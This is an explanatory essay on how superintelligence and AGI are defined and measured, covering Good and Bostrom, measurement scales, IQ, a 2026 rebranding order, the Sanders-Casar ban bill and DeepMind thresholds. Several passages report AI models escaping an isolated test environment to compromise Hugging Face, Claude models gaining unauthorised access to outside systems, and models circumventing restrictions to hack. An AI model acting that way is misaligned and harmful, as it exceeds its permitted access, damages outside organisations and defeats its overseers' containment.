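# Defining superintelligence and measuring cognitive capability across minds and software

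## What superintelligence has meant and what measuring it would require

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. When the intellect is a machine, it is called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Superintelligence is one step above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Both terms now appear in commercial contracts and draft legislation, but there is no agreed test for either. This is partly because the terms are loosely worded, but better wording alone would not solve the problem of measurement.

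### From Good to Bostrom

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition covers all intellectual activities, although the argument strictly requires only that the machine surpass people at designing machines.

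The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its present sense. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition most people now quote comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which applies the term to any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

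The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, for example, could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system. Bostrom's example is a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one Newton or Einstein arises per ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, wrote that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one.

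Unlike speed and headcount, quality has no natural numerical measure. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, illustrates this with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, and ten people searching in parallel would find it a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would involve.

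None of these definitions requires consciousness, and Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experience. The definitions also don't specify any goals, and a system can be extremely good at solving problems without being benevolent or wise.

### Four missing terms

A usable definition of superintelligence would have to specify its coverage, reference group, margin and resource budget. Coverage is the range of tasks on which the system must surpass people. The reference group is the humans the system is compared with, which could be the median adult, the best expert or a whole organisation. The margin is how far above that group the system must score. The resource budget is the time, computing power, tools and number of copies that the test allows.

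| Definition | Coverage | Reference group | Margin | Resource budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any man, however clever | "far" | none given |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much" | none given |
| Bostrom, 2014, page 22 | virtually all domains of interest | humans | "greatly" | none given |
| Bostrom, 2014, page 52 | many very general domains | the best current human minds | "greatly" | none given |

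The definitions in the last two rows come from the same book, thirty pages apart, but they differ. "Many" domains is a weaker requirement than "virtually all", while "the best current human minds" is a stronger one than "humans". Bostrom called the second version "still quite vague". That vagueness is tolerable in a book about what might happen after superintelligence arrives, but much less so for anyone who has to decide whether it has arrived.

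The budget column is empty in every row, which is a serious gap because the scores of modern AI systems can depend on how much computation they use. The leading systems are language models. A model is trained software, stored as a file of numbers called weights. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own working memory. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. A developer can let one instance write a thousand tokens before it answers, or a million, or can start ten thousand instances and keep the best answer. The weights are identical in every case, but the costs differ a good deal and the scores can too. When OpenAI's o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, the puzzles' creator François Chollet put the price at about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to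 Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Any claim that o3 was better than people at these puzzles therefore needs to include the price per task.

Writers on AGI have found the same gaps. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to "human-level intelligence" because there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way of adding abilities together and no fixed resource budget. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied different definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based only on task performance, but not under those based on a psychometric profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions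 because there was too little evidence about AI replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the tally deserves little weight. But the disagreement does not depend on fine scoring, because the definitions set different criteria for AGI.

It is possible to fill in all four terms. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families, compares an AI with teams of vetted experts or the best automated baselines under the same price caps, and requires the AI to win by a set margin in every family. (The full definition adds conditions on self-improvement and coordination.) For a family of n tasks the margin is

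m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

where A and H are the average quality of the AI's work and of the experts' work, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The paper suggests a bar of m = 2.

This is far more explicit than anything in the table, but it still misses what Good and Bostrom meant. The margin m grows with √n, so a longer test raises it even if the AI's lead stays the same. If the AI leads by a tenth of s, m is 0.5 on 25 tasks, and the AI fails, but m is 2 on 400 tasks, and it passes. The formula measures how confident a tester can be that some lead exists, so a system that is reliably but only slightly better than the experts would pass a long enough test, even though "greatly" was supposed to require a larger lead.

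Some tasks also leave no room to outperform the best humans. Many people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, which always secures at least a draw. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) therefore requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

### Rankings, intervals and ratios

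"Far", "much" and "greatly" express claims about amounts, and whether such claims make sense depends on the scale used. The standard classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. The classic example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks a mineral above any it can scratch. Its steps are unequal. According to the newsletter Notes from the Circus, corundum is roughly twice as hard as topaz, the mineral one step below it, while diamond, one step above corundum, is roughly four times as hard as corundum.

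On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts one into the other. The ratio of two temperatures depends on which scale is used, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and converting between units means multiplying by a constant (x′ = ax). Length and weight are measured on ratio scales. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

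"Twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale; a ranking is not enough. Suppose two systems score 40 and 80 on a test that only ranks them. The tester could just as validly square every score, giving 1,600 and 6,400. The order would stay the same, but "twice" would become "four times". Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence.

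Recent work on AI has mostly aimed at the interval level, where the zero point is arbitrary. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses language models as yardsticks for the difficulty of test items, aims for a ratio scale, which has a true zero. If its measure is a ratio scale, swapping one yardstick model for another should multiply every ability by the same constant, just as converting kelvin to rankine multiplies every temperature by the same constant because both scales start at absolute zero. The paper presents its data only as a check on whether the measure could be a ratio scale.

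The same progress in chess can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Players' Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its progress is linear on the Elo scale, but its strength grows exponentially, multiplying by about 1.78 a year. In chess, at least, "twice as strong" has a plain meaning, which is odds of two to one. Intelligence in general has no accepted equivalent, though Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a formula for one.

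Even the ranking of two systems can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, and system B scores 60 and 55. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 57.5. If planning counts double, B wins by 56.7 to 50, although each system's separate scores, its ability profile, have not changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this problem has no principled solution, because for any weighting that gives a precise overall score, there will be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different one. Their argument has less force where one system leads on every ability, because then no choice of positive weights can reverse the order. Good's definition describes that case, but most real systems do not fit it because they have a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities.

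### An IQ of 1,000

People have used IQ as a single number for intelligence for a century. It works as well as it does because humans who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in children in 1904, and it has held up since. A single ranking of people therefore carries real information, whether or not a single quantity underlies it. Notes from the Circus cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which the same correlations arise simply because separate abilities help one another develop.

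An IQ score is that ranking in another form. The tester finds where a person ranks among people in general and converts that rank to a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Because the score gives a rank and not an amount of intelligence, someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. About one person in 260 scores 140 or higher, and about one in 44 scores 70 or lower.

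The IQ scale therefore ends at the highest-ranked person. Among 8 billion people, that person lies about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of just under 195 (100 + 6.3 × 15). An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, a rank of roughly one in 10^784, so the scale can't measure it. Actual tests reach their limit well below 195 because their makers calibrate them on samples of thousands.

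Bostrom also objected that even if someone could establish that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we wouldn't know what else it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because data link them to school results and job performance. No such data exist for the AI, which might have special-purpose tricks for test questions and not much else. Language models are a milder example. They can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously doesn't establish human-level AGI.

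### A standard that moves

Chess was once treated as a proxy for thinking, much as IQ tests are here, because people who are good at it tend to be good at other demanding things. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat Garry Kasparov. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a November 2025 article in Scientific American, traces how the standard for "humanlike" AI has changed since then. AI programs beat professional Go players between 2015 and 2017. The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart, had been the main benchmark since 1950. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, but this drew little notice because attention had already moved to AGI, which requires competence across many domains.

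The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade each skill once machines acquire it, so as to keep "real intelligence" for themselves. He is probably partly right. But Deep Blue showed that excellent chess takes much less general ability than people had assumed, and it is reasonable to drop a proxy after it has failed.

The standard for AGI has also come to cover fewer tasks, even as the tests have become harder. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do any task a human could, including making coffee and fixing cars. When robotics lagged behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. AGI forecasts from different decades may therefore not refer to the same thing.

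Money now depends on how AGI is defined. Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI would reportedly count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, a threshold that is measurable but has little to do with cognition. The companies revised their terms in October 2025, and an independent expert panel must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". If the panel uses that definition, it will have to decide which humans the systems must outperform, by how much and at what cost.

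## Two American definitions from September 2026

In September 2026, politicians in Washington gave "superintelligence" two very different meanings. President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI, including spam filters, "superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some offenders.

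### A new name for AI

Trump announced the new name on 22 September at the United Nations General Assembly, where he said that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke to the Security Council about "harmful uses of superintelligence" and the existing law enforcement tools for dealing with them, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He was talking about AI that people already use. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

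Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to amend existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that means a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

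This definition doesn't compare systems with people. A spam filter counts as Super Intelligence because it predicts whether a message is junk. A program that recommends films also counts, as does a chess engine, which decides on moves in a virtual environment. A pocket calculator probably doesn't, because it returns an answer without predicting, recommending or deciding anything. The order doesn't specify any of the four terms of a usable definition (coverage, reference group, margin and resource budget).

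The order used the borrowed definition as a stopgap and gave Kratsios 60 days to submit a proposed statutory definition of Super Intelligence to the president. That deadline fell on 28 November, and by early December the White House had apparently not published a proposal. It is unclear whether Kratsios submitted one privately.

The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities that section 1 of the order describes, but a drafter would have to look elsewhere for a test that includes frontier models (the most capable ones available) and leaves out spam filters. Section 1 states that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the field got its name seventy years ago, and that they "amplify human ingenuity". The first statement compares the technologies with past expectations, and the second also applies to other tools, such as microscopes.

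The immediate legal effect is small. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. Mondaq sees a risk that federal vocabulary will diverge from industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, which all still refer to AI.

The new name has already caused confusion in one public argument. Trump told the General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that Trump wanted to encourage something that could "kill countless numbers of people". Trump was using the word for AI in general, while Casar meant a machine too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* inferred from the speech that Trump did not know the word had a specific meaning in the field.

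### Two versions of the ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It is still in committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could change its wording.

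Sanders and Casar have already changed their description of superintelligence once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, defined it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It included any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Their 23 September release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains".

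The later version is narrower. The earlier one only required a system to equal people, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to superintelligence. The later version also replaces "broad range," which might mean fifty tasks out of a thousand, with "most," which means more than half. It leaves out "easy modification," a phrase that would have mattered a good deal for language models because users can often raise a model's performance by giving it better tools or more time.

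Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the same day as the first summary, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the sponsors' first definition already covered a commercial product that day.

Separately from this definition, the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The table applies each wording to three kinds of software.

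| Wording | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Frontier model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order: predicts, recommends or decides | probably not covered | covered | covered |
| 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | not covered | not covered | covered if "human" means the median adult, arguable if it means the best expert |
| 23 September: exceeds humans across most domains | not covered | not covered | probably covered if "human" means the median adult, probably not if it means the best expert |
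| Any one precursor trait | not covered | not covered | covered |

The calculator and the chess engine are both far better than any person at what they do, but each does only one thing, so neither version of the ban covers them. The frontier model is harder to classify because neither version specifies which humans a system has to outperform.

Whether a model exceeds people in "most domains" also depends on how someone divides the domains. Suppose a regulator lists ten, and a model exceeds people in five of them, including mathematics. Five out of ten is not most, so the model is legal. If the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the model exceeds people in all three, the same model now exceeds people in seven domains out of twelve, and the ban applies. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's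 test as "most domains or tasks", which makes the problem worse because anyone can divide tasks as finely as they like.

### Precursor traits and AI already in use

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen explains in a November 2026 article for Reason. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such characteristic. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits also include a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

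Some of these are precursors in the ordinary sense. For example, an AI that automates AI research could start the intelligence explosion that Good described. But helping someone design a chemical weapon doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. It is on the list because it is dangerous. Deception doesn't require great intelligence, and it isn't always very dangerous. Poker programs bluff, so if the bill means deception literally, it would ban a program that can only play poker.

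Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, and cites the sponsors' September release, which stated that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research and development accounted for most of the acceleration. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

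The sponsors could answer that automating the process of AI research means automating all of it, which current models don't do. On that reading, current models might not have the first trait, but they would still have the one about hacking. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents that Sanders's office cited in support of the bill. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. So Schlangen seems to be right that the bill would ban some of today's leading models.

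The sponsors might not see this as a mistake. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and gave as examples developing biochemical weapons and AI developing new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI, which is consistent, since a program that recommends films, for example, has none of the traits.

The sponsors favor a broad definition that covers precursor traits because it would let the government act before anyone builds superintelligence. Sanders's office pointed out that major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology became difficult to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. If voluntary restraint has failed, a ban that applies only to finished superintelligence would come too late. The sponsors also propose different remedies. The new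 Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, but it would have superintelligence destroyed under its supervision.

This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not justify leaving the traits vague. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a company's managers would have to judge in advance whether a product "greatly" accelerates research. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for most of these traits.

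In November, Casar said an important priority for the next Congress was a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The present bill uses that term once and never defines it, according to Schlangen. A definition would have to separate an AI that designs its own successor from a coding assistant that helps human engineers design one, and the difference depends partly on how much of the work the engineers still do.

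### Defining superintelligence by power

The bill's second definition of superintelligence covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", regardless of how the AI compares with people. Stan describes this as the ability to plan such an outcome and carry it out. The summary of 3 September had also included "undermining" the government, which could have meant something as ordinary as a successful disinformation campaign.

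The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel conceded that the definition had confused intelligence with power. He argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, which does not require him to reason better than everyone else.

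Patel also considers what intelligence does for a whole society. He notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but that many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal commercial means, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

Readers replied that intelligence can contribute a lot to power without being all of it. For example, someone with an IQ of 70 would be unlikely to become president, even though presidents are not the smartest people alive. They also replied that an AI can copy itself and so become a large group without first winning anyone's trust. Both are reasonable points about how dangerous an intelligent AI might be, but they show only that intelligence helps a system gain power. Defining superintelligence by power requires a much closer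 correlation between intelligence and power.

The phrase about the federal government weakens the connection further. People of ordinary intelligence have overthrown many governments, usually because they commanded soldiers. An AI given command of an army might do the same with modest abilities, while a far more intelligent system on a disconnected computer might not. Connecting that system to the internet could make it illegal without changing its weights. What a system can do depends partly on its access, money and human helpers, so the definition needs a resource budget even though it never mentions human performance.

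None of this makes it a bad law. Laws on explosives apply however ingenious a bomb is, and a legislature that wants to prevent the overthrow of the government can reasonably ban the capacity to do it, whatever that capacity consists of. The proposed enforcement powers fit this aim. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But the drafters could have called this category "dangerous AI", and calling it superintelligence implies something about a system's cognitive ability that the test wouldn't establish.

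It would also be hard to test. Evaluators can't let an AI try to overthrow a government to see whether it would succeed, so they would have to test separate skills, such as hacking or planning, in a closed environment and then judge what the system could do with all of them together. Even a closed environment may not contain the system, since OpenAI's models were being tested when they compromised Hugging Face.

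### A petition, a profit target and a computing threshold

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a petition called the Statement on Superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The summary of an earlier bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes this demand.

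The petition's definition is much narrower than either version in the Sanders-Casar bill. A model that beat every human at nine out of ten cognitive tasks would exceed people in most domains, but probably not in "essentially all" of them. The definition specifies a reference group ("all humans") and a margin ("significantly"), but no resource budget. The margin is no easier to measure than Bostrom's "greatly". Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count", but that is a far more demanding standard than beating each person separately.

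A narrow definition makes it easier to agree on a ban because it excludes today's products, but the ban might then start very late. An AI could be better than everyone at hacking and virology and still fall outside the definition because it was mediocre at, say, judging people's moods. The bill's sponsors avoided that problem with their precursor traits, but this exposed them to the objection about AI already in use.

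The reported $100 billion profit test between OpenAI and Microsoft was meant to identify AGI, not superintelligence. Profit has an advantage over the other thresholds because it takes costs into account. A system that did brilliant work would not pass if its computing power cost more than the work was worth. But profit also depends on prices, competition and advertising. A developer would earn nothing from an excellent model it gave away, and might earn a great deal from a mediocre one if it had a monopoly.

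The reported test was also less objective than its profit figure made it seem, because someone would have to forecast whether OpenAI's systems could generate that much money. An expert panel now has to verify any declaration of AGI, so the decision no longer rests on a profit figure alone.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, although it can argue that its model is an exception. According to Stan, the Sanders-Casar bill's sponsors define "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and work on those systems would pause until the new department had its staff and rules in place.

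Engineers usually estimate training computation for a language model with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10^25, and is over. A developer can therefore work out whether a model will cross the line before training starts, and an inspector can check the answer against the developer's records. No other threshold discussed here allows that.

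But training computation is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods produce the same capability with fewer operations, so more and more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold as methods improve. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The threshold doesn't count computation after training, even though the same model can cost a hundred times more per task in one mode than in another, as o3 did on the coloured-grid puzzles. And a wasteful training run can pass 10^25 operations and produce a poor model.

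These weaknesses matter less if the number only decides which models the authorities examine. The European law requires testing of models that cross the threshold, but does not treat crossing it as proof of what a model can do. The Sanders-Casar bill also uses computation to decide which projects must pause, but it would still need a capability test to decide which systems are superintelligent and therefore permanently illegal.

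## Whom a superintelligence must surpass: one person, the best expert or an organisation

The Sanders-Casar bill does not specify which humans a superintelligence has to outperform. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind required it to outperform every individual person, but a 2026 paper from the same laboratory required it to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for a decade. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers.

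### Better than every individual

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates AI systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Each system is rated as either narrow or general, and a general system at the Superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence.

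The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, the grid compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a big difference for specialised skills such as programming. Most adults can't program, so even a very poor programmer would beat the median of all adults.

The generality column keeps specialised programs out of the top category. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists do, so Morris and colleagues class it as Superhuman but narrow.

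"Outperforms 100% of humans" could mean that the system has a better overall record than any one person, or that it beats the best human at each task, which is much harder. The grid uses the harder version, since its superintelligence does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Nobody is the world's best tax lawyer, number theorist and diagnostician at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly says that no human has the intelligence of an AI that equals top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, but that a large collection of top experts would have it if combined. So even a definition based on individuals compares the system with thousands of specialists, each working alone.

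A tester can estimate the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile from a sample of people, but not the 100th. Suppose a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample of a profession. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the profession would beat it (the bound is roughly 3/n for a sample of n people). In a profession of a million people, up to about 3,000 might still be better.

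To show that a system surpasses the best human expert, a tester has to find the best people in the field. This is easiest where open competitions have already ranked them, as in programming, and harder for diplomats and teachers, who have no such ranking. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, only about 200 active users still had a higher rating than the best AI coders, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

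Morris and colleagues (2023) did not propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master, though they expected the share to be very high and probably not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the choice between narrow and general and wanted five levels of generality instead. Morris and colleagues also left open whether the humans a system is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. In their example, testers should probably compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative.

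### Better than tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, but compares the ASI with an organisation instead of an individual. The ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts have the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. The ASI must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

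If the group has 20,000 members, it puts in

20,000 people × 10 years = 200,000 person-years

and the AI has about one year to do better. A group of 90,000 would also be "tens of thousands" and would put in 900,000 person-years, so the wording leaves more than a fourfold range. The paper compares these groups to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

The bar is this high partly because a single AI can run as millions of instances, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a crowd. If the reference group were one person, a tester would have to decide how many instances could take part. Comparing the AI with a large organisation avoids that decision. Genewein and colleagues also give the humans the best score that any arrangement of them could achieve, whether by one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size, so adding people can never lower their score.

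This leaves a wide gap between AGI, which the paper places at roughly the level of the median person, and ASI. The paper concedes that a system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but it doesn't name that level.

The threshold is much more specific than "greatly exceeds", but it mainly limits the humans' resources. It fixes the number of people, their time and their level of technology, but sets only a time limit for the AI. If a person-year costs $200,000, the human project would cost $40 billion. An AI that used $400 billion worth of computing power could still pass, even though people would have done the work for a tenth of the price.

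### Why human technology stops at 2010

People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI to do the task. No AI could then surpass humans, because humans could always use an equally good one. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by fixing the available technology at its 2010 level. They assume that ten years would not be enough to build an ASI from that starting point.

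The experts still have 2010 computers, so an AI gains no advantage over them by being good at arithmetic. Without computers, even an enormous amount of human work can be easy for a machine to match. Someone who does one multiplication every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year does 720,000 a year. Over 200,000 person-years, that comes to 144 billion, which a laptop doing ten billion a second would finish in about 14 seconds.

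But the threshold doesn't specify the AI's tools. Suppose the task is to develop a disease-resistant wheat, and the AI uses CRISPR gene editing, which researchers developed after 2010. Part of its lead would come from CRISPR. As laboratory tools improved, the lead would grow even if the AI stayed the same.

The paper considers an alternative "human obsolescence" definition that needs no fixed date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. For example, if an AI scores 95 alone and 97 with the help of 10,000 people, it isn't yet an ASI, because the people still contribute something.

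Genewein and colleagues reject this definition partly because it sets an even higher bar. People working with the AI might still add something long after it had surpassed any group working without it. The definition could also be misread as implying that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any cognitive work, someone would still have to direct the ASI towards results that people find useful.

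These objections are reasonable, but the rejected definition would be easier to test. Both sides would use the same AI and present-day tools, so a tester could run the comparison with real people, at least in small groups. The test could not rule out that a larger or better organised group would have helped.

### The seL4 comparison

Nobody will assemble 20,000 experts for ten years to test an AI on one task, let alone on virtually all tasks. Testing it on a hundred tasks this way would take 20 million person-years, and today's experts can't set aside what they have learned since 2010. The practical alternative is to compare AI's work with projects that people have already finished, if someone recorded how much work those projects took.

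Formal verification offers a few such projects. It means proving mathematically that software meets a specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel (the core program of an operating system) to be formally verified. The team finished in 2009, so it had roughly the technology that the DeepMind threshold allows. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

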